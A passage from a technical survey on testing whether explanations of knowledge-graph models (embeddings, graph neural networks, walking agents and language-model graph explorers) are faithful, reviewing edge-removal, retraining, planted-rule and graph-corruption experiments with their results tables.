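To test whether a trained model needs a fact to compute its answer, a researcher can remove the fact from the graph without changing the model's weights, as in the Ana example. *Explainable Representations for Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2023) applies a simple version of this test to a model that combines one vector for each aspect two entities share. The procedure leaves out each vector in turn to check whether it is necessary, then uses each one alone to check whether it is sufficient.

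She can also remove the fact from the training data and retrain the model, which shows whether the fact helped to produce a model that makes the prediction. This is the only informative test for an embedding model such as TransE. TransE doesn't use the graph at prediction time, so deleting a fact after training would leave its scores unchanged. *From Latent to Lucid* (2024), which evaluates explanations of embedding models, associates faithfulness with this second form of necessity.

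However, retraining produces a different model, which may rely on evidence that the original hardly used. Training also starts from random values, so a prediction can change even if the data stay the same. A fair comparison therefore also needs a model retrained on the complete data.

For a walking agent, the two tests can give different results. Without Ana's birthplace edge, the trained agent can't start with her birthplace, but it still tends to start with the birthplace for everyone else. Retraining without that one edge would probably not change this tendency, since the agent learned it from examples of thousands of other people.

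### One path or every path of its type

Deleting a path's edges can also break other paths that share them. For example, Ana's employer edge is on both the path to France and the path to Spain, so removing it breaks both. Deletion can also leave very similar paths in place.

Suppose Ana was born in Germany and works for two companies based in France. The agent answers France and displays a path through one of the companies. If a researcher removes that path, the agent can go through the other company and give the same answer. If the researcher removes all of Ana's ⟨employed by, based in⟩ paths, the agent may answer Germany. In that case, the path type was necessary for the answer France, although neither path was necessary on its own. An accurate explanation would be that Ana's employers are based in France, rather than that one particular company is based there.

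To test how much the agent relies on this path type in general, the researcher could remove all such paths for every test query and count how many answers change. If she also removed the employment edges from the training data and retrained the agent, she would learn whether an agent can manage without the path type. The retrained agent might manage easily, even if the original agent used employers constantly. Corrupting the relations throughout the graph is a more drastic test of the same kind.

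### Finding the facts behind an embedding

Kelpie, introduced by Rossi and colleagues, searches for the training facts that led an embedding model to its prediction. For Ana, a necessary explanation is the smallest set of facts about her whose removal, followed by retraining, makes the model rank another entity above France.

Instead of retraining the whole model for every possible set, Kelpie trains a single new vector:

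1. It adds a copy of Ana, called a mimic, to the trained model and trains the mimic's vector on all of Ana's facts. All other vectors stay fixed.
2. It trains another mimic without the facts it is testing.
3. It compares where France ranks for the two mimics. If France ranks 1st for the complete mimic and 9th for the reduced one, the removed facts have a relevance of 8.

Comparing two mimics, rather than a mimic and the original Ana, reduces the effect of random variation in training. To limit the search, Kelpie considers only the 20 facts that link Ana to the entities closest to France in the graph, and it combines them in sets of up to four. For an entity with many facts, this filter can discard one that influenced the model but lies far from the answer, which would be a drawback for a developer looking for strange influences.

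Kelpie defines sufficiency differently from the test above. It gives an entity's facts to other, randomly chosen entities and checks whether the model then makes the same prediction for them. In Rossi and colleagues' example, the model might predict that Xi Jinping is American once the training data include him as president of the USA.

Lonardi and colleagues explain that Kelpie needs this substitute because an embedding model trained on only a few triples would hardly learn meaningful vectors. But the substitute can transfer only facts that mention the entity itself. Suppose a path leads from Paris to Île-de-France, then to France, then to Europe. The whole path is sufficient to conclude that Paris is in Europe, yet Kelpie's method would return only the first triple. In Ana's case, it could return her job at Orbis but not the fact that Orbis is based in France.

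Kondylakis's independent *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper* found that Kelpie's experiments are reproducible and support its main findings. Lonardi and colleagues ran a small comparison using 50 predictions that an embedding model ranked first on FB15K-237. They removed the facts each method selected, retrained the model and recorded the predictions' new ranks. Three of the methods always select one fact: CRIAGE and Data Poisoning by estimating its effect on the model's score, and the AnyBURL Explainer by using mined rules.

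| Method | Average facts removed | Still ranked first | Average fall in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 72% | 0.58 |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 80% | 0.30 |
| Kelpie, limited to one fact | 1 | 78% | 0.28 |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 86% | 0.16 |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 96% | 0.14 |

After about four facts were removed for each prediction, 72% of the predictions still ranked first. Most of these "necessary" explanations were therefore not strictly necessary. The result doesn't show whether the model had other evidence or whether Kelpie missed the facts that mattered.

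### Comparing explanations fairly

Lonardi and colleagues propose a common framework that weighs an explanation's length against its effect. One explanation is better than another only if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. By this standard, Data Poisoning does better in the table than the other methods that remove one fact. Neither Data Poisoning nor the full version of Kelpie is better than the other, because Kelpie has a larger effect but uses more facts. Lonardi and colleagues criticize earlier studies for comparing effects while overlooking differences in length.

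They also object to measuring the effect by the fall in MRR, which gives most weight to changes near the top. Suppose two predictions both rank 2nd, for an MRR of 0.5. One method's removals move both to 3rd, while another's leave one at 2nd and move the other to 4th. Both methods lower the predictions by two places in total, but MRR falls to 0.33 with the first and only to 0.38 with the second.

The average fall in rank avoids this problem but is sensitive to outliers. CRIAGE's 0.14 comes mostly from a single prediction. Lonardi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several measures together with the length of the explanations, or testing only predictions that start at the same rank.

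Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), in *GRainsaCK*, also find that the field has no standard way to evaluate explanations. Their software library includes a test in which a language model stands in for the user and guesses the answer of the model being explained, with and without the explanation. An explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference.

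An explanation can score well on this test just because it reveals the answer. Suppose a black box answered France because of Ana's birthplace, and a separate program attached the path through Orbis, which also ends in France. A language model that sees this path will probably predict France, so the path would score as well as the real reason.

### Finding paths for graph neural networks

Many graph neural networks use the graph when they answer, so researchers can remove edges without retraining. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PaGE-Link*, use this property to find explanatory paths. PaGE-Link learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge near the two entities, and the weight controls how much information passes along that edge. Training adjusts the weights so that the network still makes its prediction, while edges on good paths get higher weights than the rest. To decide which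 paths are good, PaGE-Link adds up a score for each edge:

score(edge) = log(weight) − log(number of edges at the entity it leads to)

Every extra edge lowers a path's score because the logarithm of a weight is never positive, and highly connected entities lower it too. If someone bought vanilla cookies and the network recommends vanilla ice cream, PaGE-Link scores a path through "vanilla" higher than one through "grocery", which connects far more products. The "vanilla" path is more informative, but it doesn't show the cause if the network relied on "grocery".

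In a survey about recommended research papers, respondents chose PaGE-Link's explanation over those of two older methods in 79% of 340 responses. The question was why the model had made the recommendation, but respondents saw only the recommendation and the explanations, so their answers are evidence only of plausibility.

*Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion* introduces Power-Link, which replaces PaGE-Link's repeated search for good paths with matrix multiplication. It puts the edge weights in a matrix M, with one row and one column for each entity. Each two-step path between Ana and France adds the product of its two edge weights to their entry in M × M. If every edge has a weight of 0.5, the employer and birthplace paths each add 0.25, which gives a sum of 0.5. Training raises an averaged version of this sum, so it strengthens all the paths together instead of favouring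 the few that looked best early on.

The study tested Power-Link on nine models by removing its top paths at prediction time and counting how many predictions fell in the ranking. The results for three of the models on FB15K-237 were:

| Model | One path removed | Three paths | Five paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGCN + DistMult | 63% | 77% | 84% |
| RGCN + DistMult | 23% | 35% | 43% |
| CompGCN + TransE | 1% | 4% | 6% |

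With one path removed, PaGE-Link's figures for the same models were 59%, 22% and 1%. The results depended much more on the model than on which of these two explainers was used. For the third model, showing the top path would almost never reveal something that the prediction's rank depended on. Even the 63% counts any fall in the ranking, including a fall of one place, so it doesn't measure how often the answer changed.

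### When a small graph breaks the model

One result from the same study is hard to interpret. An older explainer, PGExplainer, marked edges for a model that combines WGCN with ConvE. Removing the marked edges changed the model's score by 0.835 on average, which suggests that they were essential. But keeping only those edges changed it by 0.836, when edges that explain the score should have kept it nearly the same. The model may have failed on any incomplete graph.

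Distribution shift, in which a model receives input unlike anything in its training data, can make a sufficiency test reject a path that the network relied on. A network that has only worked with a full graph may fail on a tiny one, even if the tiny graph contains all the evidence it needs.

Kubo and colleagues measured the effect while developing RAW-Explainer. They deleted edges at random and compared two versions of the same network, NBFNet. One had trained on the full graph and the other on graphs with some edges missing. The table gives their MRR:

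| Graph | Training | No edges deleted | 10% deleted | 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL-995 | full graph | 0.462 | 0.130 | 0.057 |
| NELL-995 | edges missing | 0.472 | 0.455 | 0.364 |
| FB15K-237 | full graph | 0.422 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| FB15K-237 | edges missing | 0.427 | 0.412 | 0.342 |

On NELL-995, the ordinary network lost 72% of its MRR when a tenth of the edges were removed, while the other network lost 4%. The remaining edges must still have contained most of the evidence, since the other network could use it. On FB15K-237, losing edges reduced MRR much less.

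RAW-Explainer therefore uses a separate network, the evaluator, to judge which edges matter. During the evaluator's training, edges far from the query entity go missing more often than close ones:

probability of deletion = min(p × distance, maximum)

On WN18RR, p is 4% and the maximum is 10%, so training drops edges at the query entity 4% of the time, edges one step further out 8%, and all others 10%. This prepares the evaluator for explanations, which usually consist of edges near the query entity. When Kubo and colleagues kept only the edges within four steps, this evaluator reached an MRR of 0.479 on WN18RR, compared with 0.369 for one trained with edges missing equally often at every distance.

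RAW-Explainer then learns edge weights that let the evaluator find the correct answer. It also runs random walks from the query entity and the top predicted answers, and keeps the explanation connected by favouring edges among the entities the walks visit most often.

The evaluator has its own weights, so edges that are sufficient for it may not be sufficient for the original network. Kubo and colleagues use the original network for their main results, so distribution shift can again distort the scores. Using the evaluator in RAW-Explainer also made little difference to these results on WN18RR. With explanations of 100 edges, MRR was 0.499 when RAW-Explainer used the evaluator and 0.494 when it used the original network.

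The next table shows how well the original network performed when it received only the 100 edges that each method selected:

| Method | WN18RR | FB15K-237 | NELL-995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-Explainer | 0.499 | 0.234 | 0.392 |
| PGExplainer | 0.470 | 0.212 | 0.305 |
| Power-Link | 0.445 | 0.157 | 0.256 |
| PaGE-Link | 0.442 | 0.151 | 0.298 |
| Random walk | 0.462 | 0.047 | 0.394 |

RAW-Explainer did better than the other learned methods on all three graphs, but the random walk in the last row, which uses no information from the network, matched it on NELL-995. When Kubo and colleagues also started the walk from the network's top two answers, it reached 0.498 on WN18RR, almost the same as RAW-Explainer. A method can therefore score well on these graphs by selecting well-placed edges, without information about how the network weighs them.

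RAW-Explainer also looks for edges that support the correct answer, whatever the network predicted. If the network wrongly answered that Ana works in Spain, RAW-Explainer would look for edges that lead the network to the correct answer, France. These edges could help a curator find the truth, but they wouldn't explain the error. Kubo and colleagues therefore also measured how far each explanation moved the correct answer's rank from where the original network placed it. By that measure, RAW-Explainer was the best method on WN18RR for explanations of up to 100 edges.

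Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026), in *Hakken*, also use a substitute network, but to avoid retraining. Their system predicts undiscovered relations between biomedical concepts, such as genes and diseases. They train a smaller graph neural network to reproduce the predictor's scores. For each path between two concepts, this substitute estimates the score from the path alone and without the path. The estimates are useful only if the substitute responds to missing facts as the real predictor would if retrained without them. The real predictor also uses sentences from scientific publications, and a path through the graph can't show their influence.

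### Graphs with planted rules

Explainers are easier to test when the correct explanation is known in advance, which researchers can ensure by generating a graph from their own rules. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) describes an early example, BA-Shapes, which attaches 80 small house-shaped patterns to a random network of 300 nodes. The model has to label each node by its position in a house, so the correct explanation for a node in a house is that house.

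Barile and colleagues' library includes two knowledge graphs with planted rules, FRUNI about university students and FTREE about family trees. In both, the correct explanation of a fact is the set of triples from which a rule generated it. The library also includes FR200K, a graph of French royal families for which people rated how intuitive each explanation was. Those ratings measure plausibility, not how the fact came to be in the graph.

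Zhang and colleagues tested PaGE-Link on two graphs with planted paths. In one, a network of authors and research papers, they added a "likes" edge from an author to a paper whenever a short path without highly connected entities joined the two. They trained a graph neural network to predict these edges, then checked whether each explainer gave higher weights to edges on the planted paths than to other edges. The probability that PaGE-Link weighted a planted-path edge above another edge was 0.93, compared with 0.83 and 0.59 for two older methods. On the other graph, an artificial shopping graph, the figures were 0.95, 0.61 and 0.58.

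These tests favour PaGE-Link because it is biased towards short paths without highly connected entities, the kind of path that Zhang and colleagues planted. An explainer with this bias could find many of the planted paths even with little information from the network.

A planted rule explains why a fact is true in the graph, but the model may have learned to predict the fact in another way. Suppose a researcher generates a graph in which everyone works in the country where their employer is based, and 90% were also born in that country. A model that uses only birthplaces will be right 90% of the time. If the test counts only the planted employer path as correct, an explainer that correctly identifies the birthplace path would fail, while one that returns the employer path would pass.

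The researcher can reduce this risk by making birthplaces independent of employers. She can then check the model's accuracy on people whose birthplace and employer point to different countries. If the model is right about nearly all of them, it can't be relying on birthplaces alone, and the employer path becomes a much better standard for judging an explainer.

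## Models that keep their accuracy on a corrupted graph

Removing one path tests one prediction. To test how much a model relies on relations in general, a researcher can corrupt the whole graph and check whether the model still answers correctly. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) did this with two models that answer multiple-choice questions and two recommenders. They altered every fact in the graph, and accuracy often changed very little.

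All four models combine vectors rather than walk through the graph as an agent. The question-answering models, RN and MHGRN, combine a vector for the text of a question and a proposed answer with a vector for the part of the graph that connects the two. RN computes the graph vector from separate paths, and MHGRN mixes this method with a graph neural network. The recommenders, KGCN and RippleNet, combine the vectors of neighbouring entities. KGCN starts from the item it may recommend, and RippleNet from the items the user has already chosen. The explanations for all four models come from the weights they give to parts of the graph, which may not match a path's effect on the score.

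### Five ways to corrupt a graph

Raman and colleagues trained each model on the intact graph and then froze it, so that it couldn't learn what the false facts stood for. They corrupted the graph in five ways:

- **Relation swapping** exchanges the relations of two random edges. In the Ana graph, it could produce (Ana, official in, Orbis) and (Spanish, employed by, Spain).
- **Relation replacement** gives an edge the relation that fits it worst, according to a separate link-prediction model.
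- **Edge rewiring** keeps the head and the relation but attaches the edge to another tail.
- **Edge deletion** removes almost all edges.
- **A learned policy**, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses which relations to replace or which edges to rewire. It may only make changes that the link-prediction model rates as least credible, and its reward depends on how well the frozen model performs on the result.

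The learned policy therefore searches for a graph that is false but still works for the model.

To measure how much meaning a corrupted graph retains, Raman and colleagues use the aggregated triple score (ATS):

ATS = (1/|T′|) × Σ s(e₁, r, e₂)

T′ is the set of edges in the corrupted graph, and s is the link-prediction model's estimate of how likely an edge is to be valid in the original graph. If a graph has four edges with estimates of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, its ATS is 0.4. The question-answering models use ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts. Its ATS was 0.940 before any changes, 0.831 after relation swapping and 0.329 after relation replacement. Swapping is mild by this measure, probably because many swaps exchange identical or similar relations.

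ATS doesn't measure whether edges are missing. It was still 0.933 after deletion, because the few remaining edges were true. Raman and colleagues therefore added two measures of structure, which compare the original and altered graphs by how many edges each entity has and how often its neighbours are connected to one another.

### The recommenders

The table gives each recommender's AUC, the percent chance that it ranks an item the user chose above one they didn't. Random guessing would score 50.

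| Graph | KGCN, MovieLens-20M | RippleNet, MovieLens-20M | KGCN, Last.FM | RippleNet, Last.FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.30 | 91.30 | 50.75 | 50.75 |
| Original | 96.62 | 97.46 | 55.99 | 56.23 |
| Relations swapped | 96.62 | 97.46 | 55.98 | 56.23 |
| Relations replaced | 96.50 | 97.45 | 55.98 | 56.22 |
| Relations replaced by policy | 96.53 | 97.25 | 56.04 | 56.28 |
| Edges rewired | 96.24 | 93.42 | 55.98 | 53.74 |
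| Edges rewired by policy | 95.79 | 95.08 | 55.49 | 54.97 |
| Edges deleted | 90.36 | 90.22 | 50.96 | 45.98 |

On MovieLens-20M, a set of film ratings, the graph raised RippleNet's score by 6.16 points. Replacing every relation lowered the score by 0.01 points, while rewiring the edges lowered it by 4.04. RippleNet evidently relies on which entities are connected and hardly at all on how they are related. If it shows a path from a watched film through its director to a recommended film, the connection may have affected the recommendation, but the label "directed by" probably didn't.

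KGCN depends even less on the facts. When Raman and colleagues gave every entity random neighbours, its score fell only to 96.21, but when they deleted the edges, it fell to 90.36. The score therefore depends on entities having neighbours, but hardly on which ones. Deletion also left both recommenders below the no-graph score on MovieLens-20M, and RippleNet worse than guessing on Last.FM. These low scores are probably due to distribution shift, so the drop after deletion overstates how much the facts contributed.

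### The question-answering models

The results for question answering, given as the percentage of correct answers, differ sharply between the two sets of questions:

| Graph | RN, CommonsenseQA | MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | RN, OpenBookQA | MHGRN, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Original | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
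| Relations replaced | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Relations replaced by policy | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |
| Edges rewired | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| Edges rewired by policy | 54.89 | 55.05 | 67.00 | 67.80 |
| Edges deleted | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |

On CommonsenseQA, the simple corruptions removed all of the accuracy gained from the graph, and only the learned policy preserved some of it. When that policy replaced relations, RN kept 1.80 of the 3.46 points it had gained and MHGRN kept 2.11 of 3.80, a little over half in each case.

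On OpenBookQA, no change to the graph made much difference, even deleting almost every edge. Raman and colleagues also replaced the graph vector with zeros, so the model had no information from the graph when it answered. MHGRN still scored 66.40, so 4.4 of the 6 points it had gained over the no-graph model can't have come from using the graph then. They may come from differences in training or from chance, since scores on OpenBookQA vary a lot between training runs. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report standard deviations of 1.19 points for MHGRN and 2.37 for a model without a graph, although they used a different text model.

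### How people rated the paths

Raman and colleagues then asked five people to rate paths that MHGRN had weighted highly. They drew ten correctly answered questions for each version of the graph and took the top path for every answer option. The raters judged whether the facts in a path were understandable and whether the path helped to find the correct answer. The averages run from 0 to 1:

| Graph | Readable, CommonsenseQA | Useful, CommonsenseQA | Readable, OpenBookQA | Useful, OpenBookQA |
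|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.232 |
| Relations replaced by policy | 0.452 | 0.268 | 0.418 | 0.156 |
| Edges rewired by policy | 0.429 | 0.285 | 0.410 | 0.179 |

The corrupted paths were worse on both counts, but the original paths weren't good either. On OpenBookQA, people found even the original paths of little use. The method partly explains this, because most of the rated paths belonged to wrong answer options and could hardly point to the right one.

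The raters also disagreed often. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.312 for readability and 0.314 for usefulness. The ratings support the claim that corruption made the paths less plausible, but with so few questions and so much disagreement, they don't reliably show how much.

### From unchanged accuracy to unfaithful paths

When they presented the work at a conference, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2021) concluded that such models do not use graph information "in a way that makes sense to humans". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

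1. A model that used relations as people do would become less accurate when someone scrambled them.
2. These models do not become less accurate.
3. Therefore they don't use relations as people do, and the paths they display are not their reasons in the human sense.

The second premise holds for the recommenders when only the relations change. It fails for CommonsenseQA, where random swaps removed both models' entire gain, as expected if the models use relations. For CommonsenseQA, the argument has to rest on the learned policy, and even that policy's changes removed almost half the gain.

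The policy is also a biased test. It was rewarded for the model's performance, so it may have made some parts of the graph more helpful to the model to make up for damage in others. Its success shows that a graph can mislead people and still help the model. This is a departure from human reasoning, but the model may still have used the original graph's relations sensibly when it had them.

The premise about human-like models is also open to question, because it assumes that the graph contains useful information. If the graph is noisy or irrelevant to the questions, a careful human would ignore most of it, and corrupting it would do little harm to their accuracy. OpenBookQA may be such a case, since the usefulness ratings were low and the deletions did no harm.

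Relation labels can also be redundant. Someone who knows that Orbis is a company can guess how Ana is connected to it without reading the label. A model with entity vectors may infer the connection in the same way, so a false label would not reduce its accuracy. The model could still reach France because Ana's employer is based there, even though it identified the employer from the entity rather than the relation.

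Average accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. Wang and colleagues trained one question-answering model twice. Each version was right on about 74% of CommonsenseQA questions, but both were right on only 69%. A corrupted graph could likewise change many answers, fixing some and making others wrong, without changing the total. Raman and colleagues report totals, so their results don't establish which predictions depended on the graph.

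Most of these objections don't apply to RippleNet's result on MovieLens-20M. The graph clearly helped, the connections clearly mattered, and the relation replacement was not optimised to preserve accuracy. The result is good evidence that the relation names in RippleNet's explanations usually aren't reasons for its recommendations, although the entities in them may be. Redundant labels could explain the result, but even then the recommender would not be relying on the names.

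Sensitivity to relations wouldn't show that a displayed path is the model's real reason either. Wang and colleagues built a program that only counts the edges around a question and an answer, grouped by relation and by the kinds of entity they join. A small network turns the counts into a score. With the same text model, this program answered 74.1% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 71.1% for MHGRN. The program doesn't reason along any path, yet scrambling the relations would change its counts and probably its answers.

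### Tests on other models

Similar results exist for link prediction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Graph Convolutional Networks in Knowledge Graph Completion*, gave entities random neighbours in graph neural networks but kept the triples that the networks were trained to predict. On FB15K-237, the MRR of CompGCN with ConvE went from 0.353 to 0.351, and that of WGCN with DistMult from 0.329 to 0.330. Li, Shomer and colleagues (2022), in *Are Message Passing Neural Networks Really Helpful for Knowledge Graph Completion?*, found that simple networks that pass no information between neighbours do about as well as graph neural networks.

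But these experiments trained new networks on corrupted graphs instead of corrupting the graph of a trained network, so the networks could learn to do without real neighbours. When researchers removed paths after training, they found that WGCN with DistMult did depend on its graph.

The largest follow-up on recommenders also changed the graph before training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KG4RecEval*, tested ten recommenders, including KGCN and RippleNet, on four datasets. They replaced the head, relation and tail of randomly chosen facts, increasing the share until every fact was false. Only one recommender, KGIN, became steadily less accurate as the share of false facts grew. The MRR of the other nine stayed between 87% and 102% of its original value. One of these, KGRec, lost 46% of its MRR on film data when the graph contained only links from each item to itself, so a recommender's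 accuracy can depend on having a graph even when it depends little on whether the facts in it are true.

Results are mixed for language models that receive facts as input. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) found that, across 12 datasets, random facts helped older language models about as much as relevant facts did. In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024), replacing entities did more harm than deleting them, and ChatGPT lost more accuracy than two smaller models. *UniRel* (2025) replaced the names of entities and relations with random identifiers, which removes their meaning without making any fact false. This hurt Qwen models more than Llama models.

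The experiment most similar to Raman and colleagues' relation swapping is in *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues, 2026). They asked three language models for hypotheses about 100 problems in battery research, giving them either a true graph or one with shuffled relations. They scored how well each hypothesis reflected the roles that the relations describe, such as cause of failure or remedy. With the true graph, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.187 higher than with the shuffled one, Llama-3.1-70B 0.010 higher, and Mistral-7B 0.080 lower. The score measures what the text mentions, not whether the hypothesis is right, but the differences between models suggest that a result from one may not hold for another.

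### What a test of walking agents would look like

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on walking agents such as MINERVA. The closest is *Learning Two-Step Hybrid Policy for Graph-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which gives reinforcement-learning agents a knowledge graph as input and randomly adds and drops edges. It doesn't change the relations, and its agents don't predict missing links.

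For an agent that walks the graph, the informative test is to replace the relations on the edges with false ones. The agent can still reach every entity it could reach before, and only the information for choosing among edges has changed. Rewiring or deleting edges changes where the agent can go, so it would miss answers however it chose edges.

With MINERVA, such a change could show whether an edge's score came from its relation or its entity. Ana's birthplace edge has a score of 1.39 and a probability of 0.4. Suppose a researcher replaces its label, "born in", with one that contributes 0 to the score. If the 1.39 came entirely from "born in", the edge's probability falls to 0.14. If Lille contributed 1.89 and "born in" contributed −0.5, the probability rises to 0.52.

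For a full test, a researcher could freeze a trained agent, swap relations on a growing share of edges, and leave the queries unchanged. The swaps should be random so that they aren't selected to protect accuracy. The researcher would count how many answers and displayed paths change and measure how far MRR falls. Repeating the test with several trained agents would show how much of the change is due to chance. The test would also need a comparison agent trained with a single label for all relations, to measure the accuracy an agent can reach without distinguishing between relations.

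Completely scrambling a graph could also cause distribution shift, and milder errors would reduce that shift. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, describe errors that language models make when they build graphs from text, including relations that are too general and relations whose meaning is reversed. These errors keep the connections plausible, so they would corrupt the graph more realistically.

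If the agent kept its accuracy and its paths despite false relations, the relations in those paths would not be its reasons. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret. An agent that explains Chuck Connors's manner of death with a path through Jack Kemp may well have chosen each edge for its relation. If so, scrambling the relations would disrupt it as surely as it would disrupt an agent with good reasons.

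## Language models that explore a graph

Language models are now widely used to answer questions from knowledge graphs. Given a question in ordinary language, such as "In which country does Ana work?", the model has to decide which relations could lead to the answer, then write the answer as text. A walking agent can answer only with the entity where it stops, but a language model can follow a path to Spain and answer "France", or answer without using any path.

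### Planning, exploring and constrained writing

In Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), a fine-tuned language model first proposes path types that might answer the question, such as ⟨employed by, based in⟩. A program follows them from Ana and collects the matching paths, and the language model reads these paths and writes an answer. The retrieved paths are only part of the prompt, so the model can still write an answer that those paths don't support, as Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) point out in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*.

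Think-on-Graph (ToG) explores the graph one step at a time and needs no additional training. A program lists the relations at the current entity, the language model picks the most promising ones, the program fetches the neighbours they lead to, and the model picks among those. After each step, the model judges whether it has enough evidence to answer. If the search reaches its maximum depth without enough evidence, the model answers from what it learned in training.

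ToG's search is narrow. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question about which American directors have worked with winners of the best actor Oscar. The graph lists 97 winners, and a search that keeps three entities per step drops the other 94, along with every director who worked only with them. The model may also check the directors' nationality from memory. In the example, it keeps Tom Hooper, who is British, because it wrongly identifies him as American. The path to Hooper would look sound because it would not show this mistake.

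Graph-Constrained Reasoning (GCR) has a language model write out whole paths but blocks every edge that the graph lacks, so the model can only write paths that exist in the graph. Suppose the model has written "Ana" and gives the next relation these probabilities: "lives in" 0.5, "employed by" 0.3, "born in" 0.15 and "speaks" 0.05. The graph has no "lives in" edge for Ana, so a program removes that option and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A second, general-purpose language model then reads several of these paths and writes the final answer without this constraint.

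Recommenders that write paths as text can also invent edges. For example, PLM-Rec learns from sample paths and then writes new ones from a customer to a product, much as a language model writes sentences. This lets it reach products that no existing path reaches, but it may show the user a connection that doesn't exist. *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* introduced PEARLM to fix this. Like GCR, it removes invalid continuations at every step.

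The constraint makes a path checkable, but it can also make the path a less accurate account of what the model ranked highest. In the example, the model ranked "lives in" first, perhaps because its training text mentioned Ana's home in France. The user sees a path through her employer, which was the highest-ranked option the constraint allowed.

### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Newer systems let the model decide when to consult the graph and when to stop. GraphWalker, an agent that Xu and colleagues trained on graded questions, has two tools and up to ten turns. One tool returns all the relations at an entity, and the other returns the triples for the relations the agent selects. For Ana, the agent might first get "employed by", "born in" and "speaks", then ask for the "employed by" triples, and then repeat both steps at Orbis.

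The agent first learns to imitate about 15,000 explorations built from random walks and 6,000 runs by a stronger model, which include dead ends and recoveries. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the agent tries each question several times, and training reinforces the runs that score above the average for that question. A run scores 1 if its answer exactly matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. On CWQ, the harder of two common sets of Freebase questions, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 68.3% to 79.6%. The agent also made more tool calls and corrected itself more often.

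MINERVA's reward also doesn't depend on which path it takes, but MINERVA must reach the right entity to get it. GraphWalker can get the full reward by recalling the answer from memory, regardless of which facts it has fetched.

Xu and colleagues guard against this in the 6,000 imitation runs by keeping a run only if every answer appears among the facts that the agent retrieved. This guarantees only that the agent had the evidence, although they say it grounds the answers in the graph rather than in memory. An agent that remembered that Ana works in France could retrieve facts until France appeared and then give the answer it had from the start. The reward used in reinforcement learning doesn't include even this condition.

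### Answers the model already has

Large language models can answer many of the benchmark questions without a graph. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to reason step by step from memory, then gave them access to Freebase through ToG and through their own system, XoG. They also tested a cut graph, using a design from *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) that deletes triples on the questions' reference paths. Here, 40% of those triples are missing. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model's answer was correct:

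| Setting | GPT-5.5, WebQSP | GPT-5.5, CWQ | Opus 4.8, WebQSP | Opus 4.8, CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 79.1 | 74.0 | 80.7 | 62.8 |
| ToG, full graph | 86.2 | 78.0 | 85.8 | 72.6 |
| ToG, cut graph | 78.6 | 74.1 | 78.6 | 68.2 |
| XoG, full graph | 87.3 | 80.5 | 89.2 | 77.6 |
| XoG, cut graph | 83.8 | 75.9 | 85.4 | 68.8 |

GPT-5.5 answered 74% of CWQ questions correctly without the graph and 78% with ToG. These add up to 152%, so it must have answered at least 52% of the questions correctly both ways. For at least two-thirds of ToG's correct answers, the model could therefore have given the answer without the path. This makes a correct answer poor evidence that the model used the path, although it may have done so.

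El Khatib and Difallah argue that XoG's gains don't come mainly from memorized facts, because the models do worse without a graph. That conclusion is fair, but the gains account for less than half of the correct answers. With GPT-5.5 on CWQ and the cut graph, XoG scores only 1.9 points higher than the model does without a graph.

Smaller models depend on the graph much more. Xu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B answers 25.7% of CWQ questions from memory, while GraphWalker, built on the same model, answers 79.6%. The questions Qwen2.5-7B can answer from memory would make up at most about a third of GraphWalker's correct answers, though training on similar questions may have taught GraphWalker some further facts. As models improve, a displayed path may therefore become less informative about where the answer came from, even if the path itself gets better.

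Some systems deliberately start from the model's memory. *KnowPath* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first has the model write down remembered triples and a path to an answer. This path guides which relations and entities the system chooses in the graph, and the system falls back on it if the search fails. With DeepSeek-V3, KnowPath answered 73.5% of CWQ questions correctly, and 64.7% when the developers removed the graph search and left only the remembered path. A path that KnowPath finds in the graph may therefore be the result of a search to confirm what the model had already written.

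If someone deletes every route to France, MINERVA can no longer answer France. A language model still can.

### Two uses of "faithful"

Many of these papers call a path faithful if the graph supports it, which usually means that all its edges exist in the graph. PEARLM's developers use the word this way, and GCR's guarantee fits this meaning. This meaning differs from all three senses of faithfulness to the model, which concern what the model did, what its answer depended on, and why it chose the path.

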